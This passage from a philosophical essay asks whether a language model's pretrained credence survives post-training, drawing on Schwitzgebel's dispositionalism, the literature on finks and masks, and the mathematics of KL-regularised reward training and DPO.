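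The other standard objection is that people's behaviour can fail to reflect their beliefs. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to act as if he approved. A recently paralysed person keeps her beliefs but can't act on them. An American who never travels may believe that there is a church in Nice without ever acting on that belief.

Liberal dispositionalists answer both objections by no longer trying to define the mental in non-mental terms. Their descriptions can mention desires and other beliefs, which answers the umbrella objection. They also count dispositions to feel, to speak silently to oneself and to draw private conclusions, so the Muscovite believes that the purges are wrong partly because he condemns them in inner speech and feels disapproval. But because the liberal version explains belief through other mental states, it is less useful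 to philosophers who wanted a theory of belief to help show that the mind is wholly physical.

### Schwitzgebel's stereotypes

Schwitzgebel worked out a liberal account in detail. On his account, an object O has a disposition if it will enter state S, or is likely to, when condition C holds. Salt is soluble, for example, because it tends to dissolve in water. A *stereotype* is a cluster of properties that people tend to associate with something. Stripes and four legs belong to the stereotype of a tiger, although a white or three-legged animal can still be a tiger. A *dispositional stereotype* contains only dispositions. The one for being hot-tempered includes responding angrily to minor provocations and cooling off slowly after a fight.

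Beliefs have stereotypes of this sort as well. Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge, which involves three kinds of disposition:

- Behavioural dispositions, such as saying that there is beer in the fridge, going there when one wants a beer, and offering one to a thirsty guest.
- Phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise at finding no beer or silently telling oneself that there is some.
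- Cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.

To believe p is to match the stereotype for believing p "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". Someone with all the dispositions in the stereotype always counts as a believer, and someone with none never does. Between these extremes, it is more accurate to say that a person believes p the more of the dispositions they have and the more central those dispositions are to the stereotype. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even someone who feels inner assent to p may not believe it, if they don't really understand the words or are self-deceived. The dispositions also hold only when other things are equal, so a miser who hides his beer from guests can still believe he has some.

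What counts as "appropriate" depends on what the description is for. Suppose a child has memorised that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. A teacher predicting her score on a quiz about dates may say that she believes it. Someone interested in her understanding of history may not. The best short description of her state of mind differs between the two cases even though her state of mind is the same.

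Some people match the stereotype for a belief only partly, so they count neither as having the belief nor as lacking it. Schwitzgebel calls this *in-between believing* and distinguishes it from moderate confidence. A student of Spanish may insist that all nouns ending in "a" are feminine and yet correctly use "anarquista" as masculine when speaking of a man. She is confident of the rule in some situations and ready to reject it in others, which is different from being 60% sure of it. In the same way, a model that gave "five arches" a probability of 0.89 in English and 0.51 in French would not have a credence of 0.70, even though that is the average.

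Moderate confidence weakens the match predictably. As confidence in p falls, a person hesitates to assert p, adds qualifications, refuses to assert it when an error would have serious consequences, and feels less surprise if it turns out to be false. A less confident host says he will check whether there is any beer instead of offering a guest one. This suggests that the account can be extended to precise credences by giving each its own stereotype, so that the dispositions characteristic of 0.70 differ from those characteristic of 0.89.

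*Interpretationists* also treat inner structure as incidental, but they define belief through the practice of attributing it. To take Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* toward a system is to credit it with beliefs and desires and predict that it will act rationally on them. If a woman boards up her windows, stocks up on food and makes certain phone calls, the belief that a hurricane may be coming makes sense of everything she does. For Dennett, having the belief is no more than fitting such a pattern. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to work out a stranger's language from behaviour alone, which requires also attributing beliefs and desires to the stranger. For Davidson, a believer is a being that could in principle be interpreted this way. Both accepted that two incompatible interpretations may be equally good, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct. One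 interpreter might credit the post-trained model with a credence of 0.89, and another with a credence of 0.70 and a strong preference for firm answers. If both predicted everything the model does equally well, an interpretationist could refuse to choose between "replaced" and "kept but masked".

### A test for a post-trained model

To apply Schwitzgebel's account to the bridge, a researcher can predict how a model with each credence would respond to a range of tests, then check which set of predictions the post-trained model matches.

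| Disposition | Test | Credence of 0.70 | Credence of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | Ask in many wordings whether the bridge had five arches | "Probably" | "Yes" |
| Stated confidence | Ask for a probability | About 70% | About 89% |
| Inferences from p | Ask how likely it is that the bridge had more than four arches | 70% or more | 89% or more |
| Bets | Offer a dollar if p is true, or a dollar if a ball drawn from an urn with 80 red balls in 100 is red | Chooses the urn | Chooses the bridge |
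| Plans that rely on p | Let the model pay $20 to check an archive before ordering materials, when a mistake would cost $100 | Checks first | Orders at once |
| Response to evidence | Supply a report against p that is four times as likely if p is false | Falls to about 37% | Falls to about 67% |
| Languages and formats | Repeat the other tests in French, in a form and in a programming task | Same results | Same results |

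Five arches are more than four, so in the inference test the second proposition must be at least as probable as the first. An answer of 75% would fit a credence of 0.70 but conflict with 0.89, while an answer of 95% would fit both. In the test of plans, the expected cost of ordering without checking is $30 at a credence of 0.70, which is above the $20 fee, and $11 at 0.89, which is below it. In the test of response to evidence, a credence of 0.70 means odds of 7 to 3 in favour of p. Dividing these odds by four to account for the report gives 7 to 12, or a probability of about 0.37.

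Chisholm's objection still applies to tests that use bets and plans, because choices depend on what the model wants as well as on what it believes. A model trained to avoid gambling would turn down an 80-cent ticket on the bridge whatever its credence. Offering a choice between two bets with the same prize mostly solves this problem, since a dislike of gambling counts equally against both.

Suppose that post-training consisted of short, confident answers to factual questions and changed only the first two results. The model answers "Yes" and reports 89%, but it still chooses the urn, pays to check the archive and lowers its probability to 37% when it reads the contrary report. Most of its dispositions still match a credence of 0.70, so a dispositionalist can say that the credence has largely stayed where it was and that the model now overstates it. A dispositionalist therefore need not treat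 a changed answer as a changed credence. But if every result in the table had moved to the 0.89 column, and nothing exceptional were keeping the old dispositions from showing, the credence would be 0.89 even if traces of the old value remained in the network.

Many results would fall between these extremes, and counting the rows would not settle them. A developer who wants to predict what the model will tell users can reasonably give most weight to its direct answers, while a builder about to let it order stone should care more about its plans. They could describe the same model differently while agreeing on all the facts. Schwitzgebel holds that once someone's dispositions are clear, it is a mistake to ask what the person *really* believes.

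In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Schwitzgebel argues that psychological questionnaires capture what people say and can mislead about how they generally act. A man may sincerely say that women and men are equally intelligent, for example, and still be surprised when a woman makes a clever remark. Comparisons that rely on asking a model direct questions have the same weakness. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008) describes cases like the man's as a gap between a judgement made at a particular moment and a standing belief. A model's reply to one prompt is closer to a momentary judgement.

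Experiments suggest that mixed profiles can occur in real models but are probably not typical of the most capable ones. Yamin and colleagues tested models whose decisions did not fully match their reports, while Smolin and Wilder found that highly capable models were fairly consistent across different instructions. Neither group compared a model before and after post-training, so mixed profiles might be more common just after training that targets only one kind of response.

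The pretrained model is harder to test, because a researcher would have to write each test as a document for it to continue, such as a transcript of someone choosing between two bets. The results could depend heavily on the kind of document. If the model tended to write "six" in a guidebook and "five" in a surveyor's report, its dispositions would not amount to a credence of 0.70 or any other single value. A dispositionalist could conclude that post-training had produced the model's first stable credence about the bridge.

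Hofweber and colleagues reach the verdict "never there" by a different route, relying on what training selected a state to do. Schwitzgebel thinks a believer's causal history matters only if having certain dispositions requires it. On his account, the pretrained model would have had a credence if it had shown the right pattern of dispositions, whatever pretraining rewarded. For the same reason, a rise to 0.89 could be a real change of credence even if it happened only because human raters liked plain affirmative answers.

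### Belief without feeling

A large part of Schwitzgebel's stereotype concerns conscious experience, and a language model may have none. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he argues that an entity with no conscious experience would be at best an in-between believer, lacking an important part of the pattern. He expects people to disagree for a long time about whether any AI system is conscious. Meanwhile, they will still want a short way to say that a robot "knows" which drawer the pills are in.

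For this purpose he proposes a reduced notion, *belief\** (pronounced "belief-star"), which requires only behavioural dispositions and those cognitive ones that can be spelled out in terms of behaviour. A language model believes\* p if it meets roughly these conditions:

- It consistently outputs p, or something equivalent, in reply to direct questions about p.
- It often outputs p when p is relevant to something else that it is writing.
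- It rarely denies p, claims not to know whether p is true, or denies obvious consequences of p.
- When p and its other beliefs\* together imply q, and q matters to the text, it commonly outputs q or enters a state that makes q more likely to appear later.
- These dispositions are fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence against p.

Schwitzgebel found that models available in early 2025 often failed these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet told him that the element two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table was iron, then listed the elements and ended by naming cobalt. Even so, he thought models came close enough to believing\* that Paris is the capital of France. Developers have released much more capable models since then, and the consistency that Smolin and Wilder found in 2026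 suggests the notion now applies more widely.

The five conditions concern outright belief, so a credence\* would need further tests, like those of bets and plans in the table. With those tests added, the absence of feeling makes little difference to whether the 0.70 survives post-training. If neither the pretrained nor the post-trained model feels anything, both lack the same part of the stereotype and can differ only in the rest of it. The exception would be if post-training itself made the model conscious.

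Feeling matters more to whether a credence can be hidden. Liberal dispositionalists could credit the silent Muscovite with a belief partly because of what he felt and told himself, but belief\* leaves those experiences out. A model whose answers fit 0.89 could still have a credence\* of 0.70 only if its behaviour would show it in some possible circumstances.

### The argument from unknown architecture

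The strongest reason to accept the dispositional view is that we can apply it to a mind whose workings nobody understands. In the blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel imagines an alien, Alpha-1, whose internal structure is unknown. Alpha-1 says that there is beer in the fridge, goes there when it wants one, is surprised if the beer is gone, and draws the usual conclusions. He thinks this is enough to make Alpha-1 a believer, whatever its internal structure turns out to be.

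A thought experiment in Schwitzgebel's paper on robots supports the same conclusion. Suppose people reserved "belief" for minds built like ours and said that a friend with a different inner structure but the same dispositions had a *schmelief*. They would soon want a third word for what believers and schmelievers have in common, because those dispositions let them predict what a friend will do, feel and infer. The third word would be more useful than the other two, and Schwitzgebel suggests that "belief" should have meant this all along.

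Language models are a real case of minds, or possible minds, with an unfamiliar structure. A researcher can have all of a network's parameters without knowing which of them, if any, store a belief about the bridge. Outsiders can run the tests in the table even if a company gives the public access only to a model's outputs.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, adds that theories based on stored contents raise questions that may have no answers. Someone who believes that the bridge had five arches also believes that it had more than four, had an odd number and did not have six. It is unclear which of these contents the mind stores separately, which it derives, and which caused a particular action. It is also hard to say what a half-stored content would be, although beliefs often form and fade gradually. A dispositionalist doesn't have to answer these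 questions.

Defenders of stored representations can reply that storage need not be so literal. Schwitzgebel thinks this reply leads to a dilemma. If any structure that produces the right dispositions counts as a stored representation of p, their view is effectively dispositionalism. If they require something more specific, their view depends on a claim about how minds work that research may prove wrong. He concedes that if a representational theory turned out to be exactly right about the architecture, scientists would have a stronger reason to use the word "belief" in that theory's sense.

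Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who favour such a theory, object that dispositionalism describes a pattern without explaining it. For example, saying that a woman tends to go to the fridge when she wants beer does little to explain why she went. Schwitzgebel replies with a comparison to personality. Something in extraverts' brains explains why they talk more at parties, but nobody would define extraversion as having an internal switch set to "E" just to have a cause to cite. If researchers found such a switch, a dispositionalist could accept that it explains the pattern and still hold that extraversion is the pattern. He also notes that dispositions can be part of good explanations, as when a glass breaks because it was fragile.

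This defends the definition well, but it doesn't explain what produces the dispositions. Suppose two post-trained models both give the 0.89 result on every test. Training has changed the first model's computation from the start, while the second model's early layers still compute a value of 0.70, which a later layer raises before it can affect any output. If the models also respond alike in all other circumstances, they have the same credence on Schwitzgebel's account. Yet a small amount of further training might undo the later layer's change and bring back 0.70 in the second model only. A dispositionalist could count responses to further training as part of the pattern, but it is unclear whether they belong there, since people don't usually decide what someone believes now by asking what retraining would make them believe.

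## When a disposition is blocked and when it is lost

For a dispositionalist, a credence can survive a changed answer if the model's other dispositions stay much the same. It might also survive if the old dispositions remain but no longer show in the model's behavior. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it would survive a fall. Similarly, if a credence of 0.70 is a pattern of dispositions, post-training might have blocked the pattern without removing it. Even someone who doesn't appeal to stored representations could then conclude that the credence was kept but masked. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about what separates a blocked disposition from a lost one, mostly with examples about glasses, poisons and electrical wires.

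### The simple conditional analysis

On the *simple conditional analysis*, an object is disposed to give response M to stimulus C exactly when it would give M if C occurred. Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all accepted this analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). On this analysis, the post-trained model has lost its old disposition to answer "Probably" when asked about the bridge, since it would now answer "Yes".

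The philosopher C. B. Martin found a counterexample. A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a device that senses the conductor and instantly makes the wire dead. Until then the wire is live, but it would not conduct if a conductor touched it. Martin called such a device a *fink*, meaning something that removes a disposition in the circumstances that would have revealed it. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), points out that a fast circuit breaker could do this, as long as the response takes some time, like a flow of current long enough to electrocute someone.

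*Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (Handfield and Bird, 2007) illustrates the difference between a fink and a mask with a fire in a hearth. If the fire gets too hot, a detector could set off a sprinkler that puts it out. The sprinkler is a fink, because it removes the fire's power to burn the house down. Or the detector could drop steel plates around the fireplace. The plates are a mask, because the fire keeps that power but can't reach the rest of the house. The simple analysis can also wrongly attribute a disposition to an object that lacks it. An iron pot with a grenade attached would break if someone struck it, but the pot only *mimics* fragility.

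Finks, masks and mimics could all occur with a language model. A program that swapped in different parameters whenever a question mentioned bridges would be a fink. A program that deleted "probably" from every reply would be a mask, and one that inserted it into every reply would make a model with a credence of 0.89 mimic a less confident one.

Masks can also be partial. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, gives the example of a lid that keeps most of the heat in a cup of tea but not all of it. Similarly, bubble wrap might only lower a glass's chance of breaking. Turyn distinguishes partial masking from chance, since nothing masks a fair coin's disposition to land tails when it lands heads. So if a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 and a program draws "No", that draw is not evidence of a mask. Such evidence would have to show that some interfering factor changed the probability.

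### Stingy Joe and the bomb

The dispositions that go with a belief can be blocked without being lost, just as a glass's disposition to break can. In Schwitzgebel's example, a miser named Joe won't admit to a thirsty guest that he has beer in his fridge. In another version, Joe keeps quiet because speaking would set off a hair-trigger bomb. His silence is not evidence that he doesn't believe the beer is there.

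Circumstances like these are *excusing conditions*. One way to understand them is as unstated "if" clauses in the description of a belief. Joe is disposed to agree that there is beer in his fridge if he hears the question, if he understands the language, if he hasn't decided to lie, and so on, with no obvious end to the list. Everyday generalisations have such clauses too. For example, traffic in Los Angeles slows down at five o'clock on weekdays, if it isn't a holiday and a snowstorm hasn't closed the freeways.

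Some excuses are weaker than others. If Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a beer, it is unclear whether he believes that there is beer in the fridge. If he understands a guest's question, is under no pressure and has no wish to lie, but still says that there is no beer, the natural conclusion is that he doesn't realise it is there.

Schwitzgebel considers whether *containment* explains the difference. When an excuse is good, Joe departs from the typical pattern only in a narrow range of circumstances. Once the guest leaves, he again acts like a man with beer in his fridge, and even while the guest is there he may silently tell himself about it. A denial without an excuse suggests that he will depart from the pattern in many other ways. But Schwitzgebel doubts that containment adds a real rule, because excusing a deviation already involves judging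 that the general description remains broadly right. In practice, one has to estimate how wide the range of exceptions is and decide how much they matter.

These two judgements can conflict for the post-trained model. Suppose it gives 0.89 when it chats with users but still relies on 0.70 when it plans purchases, fills in forms or continues a document. The deviation looks contained because chat is only one kind of situation. But chat is also most of what an assistant does, so a developer may reasonably refuse to treat it as a marginal exception.

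An excuse also requires something else that explains the behavior. Joe's motive for keeping quiet explains his silence. A model might have a similar excuse if post-training gave it a preference for firm answers, in which case its plans and bets would still fit a credence of 0.70. If the extra firmness appeared in every task that involved the bridge and served no other aim, nothing would excuse it, and the model's credence would be 0.89.

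### Inside and outside the network

Developers can change a model's answers without training it by using a *system prompt*, which is text placed before the user's question, such as an instruction to reply like a confident tour guide. The prompt affects the model's activations but leaves its parameters unchanged, much as packing foam leaves the glass unchanged. Post-training changes the parameters, so if it masks the old credence, the mask is part of the model that has the credence. Philosophers call this an *intrinsic mask*, and many think such masks are impossible.

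The distinction matters because of Lewis's principle that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. He imagines a sorcerer who becomes fond of one glass from a production line and resolves to cast a protective spell if anyone strikes it. The glass is just as fragile as its duplicates, because the protection comes from the sorcerer. Two copies of a parameter file are likewise duplicates, so giving one of them a system prompt does not change what that network is disposed to do. A pretrained network and its post-trained successor are not duplicates, so the principle does not settle whether they share any dispositions.

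One also has to specify which object has the disposition. In another of Handfield and Bird's examples, a pile of uranium is large enough to melt down, but a fail-safe mechanism will drop boron rods into it if radiation rises. The uranium is disposed to melt down, but the system that includes the rods and the mechanism is not. Similarly, a network might be disposed to answer "Probably" even though the commercial product, which also includes a system prompt and a filter, is not. If the credence instead belongs to a single thread of conversation, as Chalmers's account suggests, then a mask outside the network could be an intrinsic part of the thread, because the system prompt is present throughout.

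### The dispute over intrinsic masks

Handfield and Bird consider a glass that the sorcerer has enchanted in advance, so that the glass itself would lose its brittle structure as soon as anyone struck it. They think this glass is not fragile. They extend the point from finks to masks with two milk drinkers. Joon cannot digest lactose, so he adds the enzyme lactase to his drink. He is still lactose intolerant, and the added enzyme masks his intolerance. Jim's body makes lactase. If an internal safeguard could be a mask, we would have to call Jim lactose intolerant too, along with everyone else who can digest milk.

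Handfield's *Unfinkable dispositions* describes a test proposed by Sungho Choi, another opponent of intrinsic masks. When it is unclear whether an object has a disposition, the test is whether some duplicate of it, under the same laws, clearly does. A boxed glass has duplicates outside boxes that are clearly fragile. Every duplicate of the enchanted glass is also enchanted, so none is clearly fragile. By this test, a post-trained network that never gives the old answer has no masked disposition to give it, because every copy of the network would respond the same way.

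Lauren Ashwell's example of a poisonous berry supports the other side. The berry's flesh is toxic, but its skin is indigestible, so people can swallow it whole without harm. Peeling the berry seems to expose a poison that was already there. In *Superficial Dispositionalism*, Ashwell argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept intrinsic ones. Randolph Clarke also defends them. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, recounts two of Clarke's cases. In the first, a strong man has an internal condition that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. In the second, Clarke, as a boy, runs for a touchdown and drops the ball. Clarke thinks that he was able to score but that his tendency to drop the ball masked this ability.

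Choi replies that this reasoning leads to absurd conclusions. Aluminium has the kind of structure that makes other metals rust, but it forms a protective layer of oxide. A bird is heavy enough to fall out of the sky, but it stays up by flying. If internal safeguards only mask dispositions, then aluminium is disposed to rust and healthy birds are disposed to fall.

Matthew Tugby tries to separate the plausible cases from the absurd ones. He imagines a robot with enough charge in its body to kill anyone who touches it, and a detachable component that disconnects the battery at the first touch. Removing the component would make the robot deadly without adding anything to it. Tugby finds it mysterious that a mere absence could create a new disposition, and concludes that the robot was disposed to electrocute people all along. He proposes two conditions that are together enough for an object to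 have a disposition that something within it blocks: the object has a part that we would ordinarily think gives it the disposition, and the interfering factor can be removed without any other positive change. Aluminium fails the second condition because the only way to stop it forming its protective skin is to turn it into a different material, such as an alloy.

A post-trained network would pass Tugby's test if training had added a separate component that overrides an intact older one. It would fail if training had altered the same parameters that produced the old answer, since undoing the change would then mean giving those parameters new values. In that case, the network would be more like aluminium than like the robot. Tugby's test is therefore useful only to someone who already knows a good deal about the network's internals.

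Kittle suggests that the dispute partly comes from incomplete descriptions. A bird that is not disposed to fall in ordinary air is disposed to fall in a vacuum. Dispositions also differ in how often something must display them to count as having them. If a bird must fly in 90% of cases to count as disposed to fly, it can also be disposed to fall in the same circumstances only if falling in 10% of cases or fewer is enough. But a boy might count as disposed to score if he scores on 30% of attempts, and as disposed to drop the ball if he drops it on 20%. He can have both dispositions, and one can then interfere with the other. On this approach, a model could be disposed to rely on 0.70 in documents and on 0.89 in chats without either disposition masking the other.

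### Permanent interference

Handfield and Bird allow one possible exception. Michael Fara claims that someone who gets a stomach ache from lemons keeps that disposition for a while after drinking milk, even though the milk inside him prevents the ache. An operation that permanently improved his digestion would remove the disposition. Handfield and Bird are not sure that Fara is right about the milk, but they accept for the sake of argument that an internal mask is possible if it is temporary. If the interference is both intrinsic and relatively permanent, the object does not have the disposition.

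Post-training changes a network's parameters, and every new conversation starts from those parameters, so the changes are as permanent as anything else about the network. If the post-trained network would respond as if its credence were 0.89 in all circumstances, then on Handfield and Bird's principle it has no disposition to respond in any other way. In that case, the correct verdict is that the old credence has been "replaced".

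However, this argument leaves room for hidden beliefs, as the case of stingy Joe shows. Joe's stinginess is part of him and may last all his life, so on Handfield and Bird's principle he has no disposition to offer beer to guests. He still believes that he has beer, because the belief never consisted in that disposition alone. He goes to the fridge when he is thirsty, and he would offer a guest a beer if he wanted the guest to have one. Similarly, post-training could permanently remove the model's disposition to answer "Probably" while its inferences, bets and plans still fit a credence of 0.70. Someone who rejects intrinsic masks altogether can accept that this model still has its old credence. Their argument rules out only an old credence that no longer has any of its typical effects.

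Handfield and Bird have a further argument against the view that such a credence could survive. They were writing about what it is to follow a rule, such as the rule for addition. Martin and John Heil had proposed that a person who makes mistakes can still have a disposition to add correctly, with something interfering. Handfield and Bird consider Saul, who adds 189 and 277 and gets 456 instead of 466 because his memory is poor. If opposed dispositions can coexist, Saul is disposed to give both answers. Martin and Heil would then have to explain why he is following the rule for addition and not some deviant rule that 456 fits. Handfield and Bird call this the *privileging problem*.

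The same problem arises for the bridge. If the network were disposed to respond both as if its credence in p were 0.70 and as if it were 0.89, something would have to make the older disposition the model's real credence. That could be a component of the network. In a pocket calculator, the processor seems to do the adding, while the display only limits how many digits appear. Perhaps some early layers of the network similarly settle the credence and later layers distort it. Handfield and Bird object that this raises the same problem again, since one must now explain why this part, and not a larger part that includes the distortion, determines what the whole is disposed to do.

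They don't think the problem is insoluble, and they mention evolutionary function as one possible answer. For a network, the nearest equivalent is what training selected its parts to do, which would not necessarily favour the 0.70. Hofweber and colleagues appeal to the same kind of history to argue that the pretrained model had no belief in the first place.

### One model under rival analyses

The main analyses of dispositions can disagree about the same model. Suppose human raters disliked precise claims about old buildings, and post-training lowered the model's probability of "Yes" in ordinary chats from 0.70 to 0.24. A researcher then asks about the bridge in 100 varied prompts, and in 8 of them the probability is close to 0.70.

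One approach keeps a single conditional but limits it to *ideal conditions*. In Handfield's version, conditions are ideal when there are no external finks or masks and the actual laws of nature hold. The researcher would remove any system prompt and filter, then ask the question. If the model still gives 0.24, it has lost the general disposition to give 0.70. The eight exceptions would show at most a narrower disposition, perhaps to give 0.70 when the question comes inside a surveyor's report.

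Lewis's own analysis is roughly that an object is disposed to give a response if it has an intrinsic property that would join with the stimulus to cause the response, provided the object kept the property for long enough. This gives the right answer about the wire with the fink, because the wire would have conducted if it had kept the free electrons that make it live. But the analysis doesn't help show that the network still has the old credence. A network's parameters stay the same while it computes an answer, so supposing that it keeps them changes nothing, and the result is still 0.24.

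Lewis prefers to handle masks by describing the stimulus more exactly. A poison is a substance that kills if someone swallows it "without its antidote". The matching description for the network would be that it gives 0.70 when asked the question without the effects of post-training, but a network without those effects is a different network.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman replaced the single conditional with a proportion. Vetter (2011) sets out their view in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*. An object is disposed to M when C if it would M in "some suitable proportion" of C-cases. A C-case is one specific way for the stimulus to occur, such as a drop from one metre onto a floor of a certain hardness. They were partly responding to objects with an "Achilles' heel". For example, a sturdy concrete block may break if it lands on a certain corner at exactly the right angle. The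 block isn't fragile, even though some precise conditionals about its breaking are true.

If the old response returns in 8 of 100 prompts, those cases look like an Achilles' heel. If it returned in 60, the model would still have the old disposition to a considerable degree, and the 0.24 might look like the exception. Context determines what proportion is suitable, so the verdict need not change at any fixed point between 8 and 60. This fits Schwitzgebel's view that there are in-between cases of belief.

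But the same model could produce both figures. Suppose the old response appears whenever the question comes inside a document, and never in a chat. A researcher who writes 8 documents and 92 chats will find it in 8% of the prompts, while one who writes 60 documents and 40 chats will find it in 60%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the general form of this difficulty for Manley and Wasserman, who need a non-arbitrary way to compare the sizes of infinite sets of cases. If prompts were weighted by how often users write them, the model's dispositions would change whenever the mix of prompts did, even though the network stayed the same.

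Vetter's refinement of the proportion analysis helps with systems whose replies are sampled at random. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, a dropped plate has a tiny chance of flying off sideways, however precisely one describes the drop, so no description guarantees that it will break. Vetter proposes treating each complete possible course of events as a separate case with its own outcome. For a language model, each possible draw from its probabilities would be a case, so a prompt that produced the old answer half of the time would count half as much as one that always produced it.

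According to the *powers* view, dispositions are basic features of the world and don't depend on the truth of any conditional. Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum represent them as vectors, which have a direction and a strength and add up as forces do. A glass in packing foam has a power towards breaking, and the foam contributes an opposing power. The glass breaks only if the sum crosses a threshold. On this view, an intrinsic mask isn't puzzling, because it is an opposing power that belongs to the object itself.

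On this view, the number of prompts that bring back the old response is only evidence of how often the opposing power is weak enough for the old one to take effect. The old power could still be present if the number were zero. The disadvantage is that a combined effect doesn't determine which powers produced it. A force of 5 newtons to the right and one of 3 newtons to the left move a block in the same way as a single force of 2 newtons to the right. A powers theorist who claims that the old tendency survives therefore needs some reason to think the network has two tendencies rather than one weaker one.

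### The additive case

Reward training seems to supply the reason, because its ideal result is a sum in which the old value appears as a separate term. The sum follows from the training objective with a drift penalty, which for a fixed question is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Li and colleagues rely on its exact solution. With a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities sum to one, the solution is

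$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To prove this, take logarithms and rearrange, which expresses the reward in terms of the two sets of probabilities:

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

When we substitute this for $r(y)$ in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

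$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best solution. Dividing its probability for "Yes" by its probability for "No" removes $Z$, and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{Yes})}{\pi^*(\text{No})} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{Yes})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{No})} + \frac{r(\text{Yes}) - r(\text{No})}{\beta}$$

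The new log-odds equal the old log-odds plus a reward term. As before, the pretrained model is the reference, so the old log-odds are 0.85, and "Yes" and "No" are the only answers. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward for "Yes" is 0.2 lower than the reward for "No", the reward term is −0.2/0.1 = −2.0. The new log-odds are then about −1.15, a probability of 0.24 for "Yes".

This solution was already familiar when Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used it to simplify training in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They rewrote the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, as in the third equation above, so that they could train the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still presents this solution as the basis of the method.

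Real training only approximates the ideal solution, and the equation does not apply to training recipes that omit the drift penalty. If the reference were a fine-tuned model that already gave "Yes" a probability of 0.80, the old log-odds in the equation would be 1.39. Subtracting 2.0 would give a probability of about 0.35, and the pretrained model's 0.85 would not enter the calculation.

Even in the ideal case, the sum can naturally be read in two ways. A powers theorist can treat the 0.85 as the old tendency, still present, and the −2.0 as an opposing one that training added, so that the old credence is "kept but masked". *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets the same mathematics as an update, in which the reference model provides the prior probabilities and the reward provides the evidence. Someone with a credence of 0.70 in p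 who receives evidence that is 7.4 times as likely if p is false as if p is true will also end up at 0.24. We would say that she has changed her mind, not that the evidence is masking her old credence, even though that credence is one of the terms in the calculation.

The comparison between reward and evidence is imperfect because the reward may have nothing to do with bridges. If it reflects the raters' dislike of precise claims, it is evidence about which answers they want. Updating on it would change the model's forecast of suitable text, and its credence about the arches might or might not change too. The equation applies in all these cases, so we cannot use it to tell which one occurred.

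A term in the equation also doesn't have to be a separate part of the trained network. The 0.85 describes the reference model, another network that the developer uses for comparison during training. The equation holds for any two models that give every answer a nonzero probability, because one can always define the reward as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. For example, if an unrelated model gives "Yes" log-odds of 3.0, or a probability of 0.95, the post-trained model's −1.15 equals 3.0 minus 4.15. This doesn't mean that the unrelated model's confidence survives inside the post-trained model behind a mask of −4.15.

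Two small networks illustrate the difference. In the first, a single parameter produces the log-odds. It was 0.85 after pretraining, and reward training moved it step by step to −1.15, so the value 0.85 is no longer anywhere in the network. The second network produces the log-odds by adding two parameters. Training left the first at 0.85 and moved the second from 0 to −2.0, so the output is again −1.15. In both networks the new log-odds equal the old log-odds minus 2.0, but only the second network still has a part that corresponds to the old value.

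If the second parameter operated only in chats, the network would return to 0.70 in other settings, and a researcher could discover this by testing its behaviour. If it operated everywhere, no prompt would distinguish the two networks, and Handfield and Bird's principle would imply that neither is disposed to give 0.70. A powers theorist could still say that the second network is, but only after looking inside it and deciding that the parameter at 0.85 is a tendency in its own right.

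## Belief as an internal state with a functional role

Two networks can give the same answer to every prompt even though only one of them still has a parameter at 0.85, the log-odds of the old 0.70 credence. Dispositionalists find it hard to say why that parameter should matter. For representationalists, a belief is something inside the believer, so the parameter is a natural place to look for the old credence. But they count a leftover trace as a belief only if it also plays the functional role of a belief, so whether the 0.70 credence survives depends on what that role includes.

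### Stored representations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and then doesn't think about it for several days. When a video about molluscs comes on, Kai remembers the fact and mentions it. On the representational view, Kai's mind stored something that meant "garden snails are hermaphrodites", and that item later helped cause the remark.

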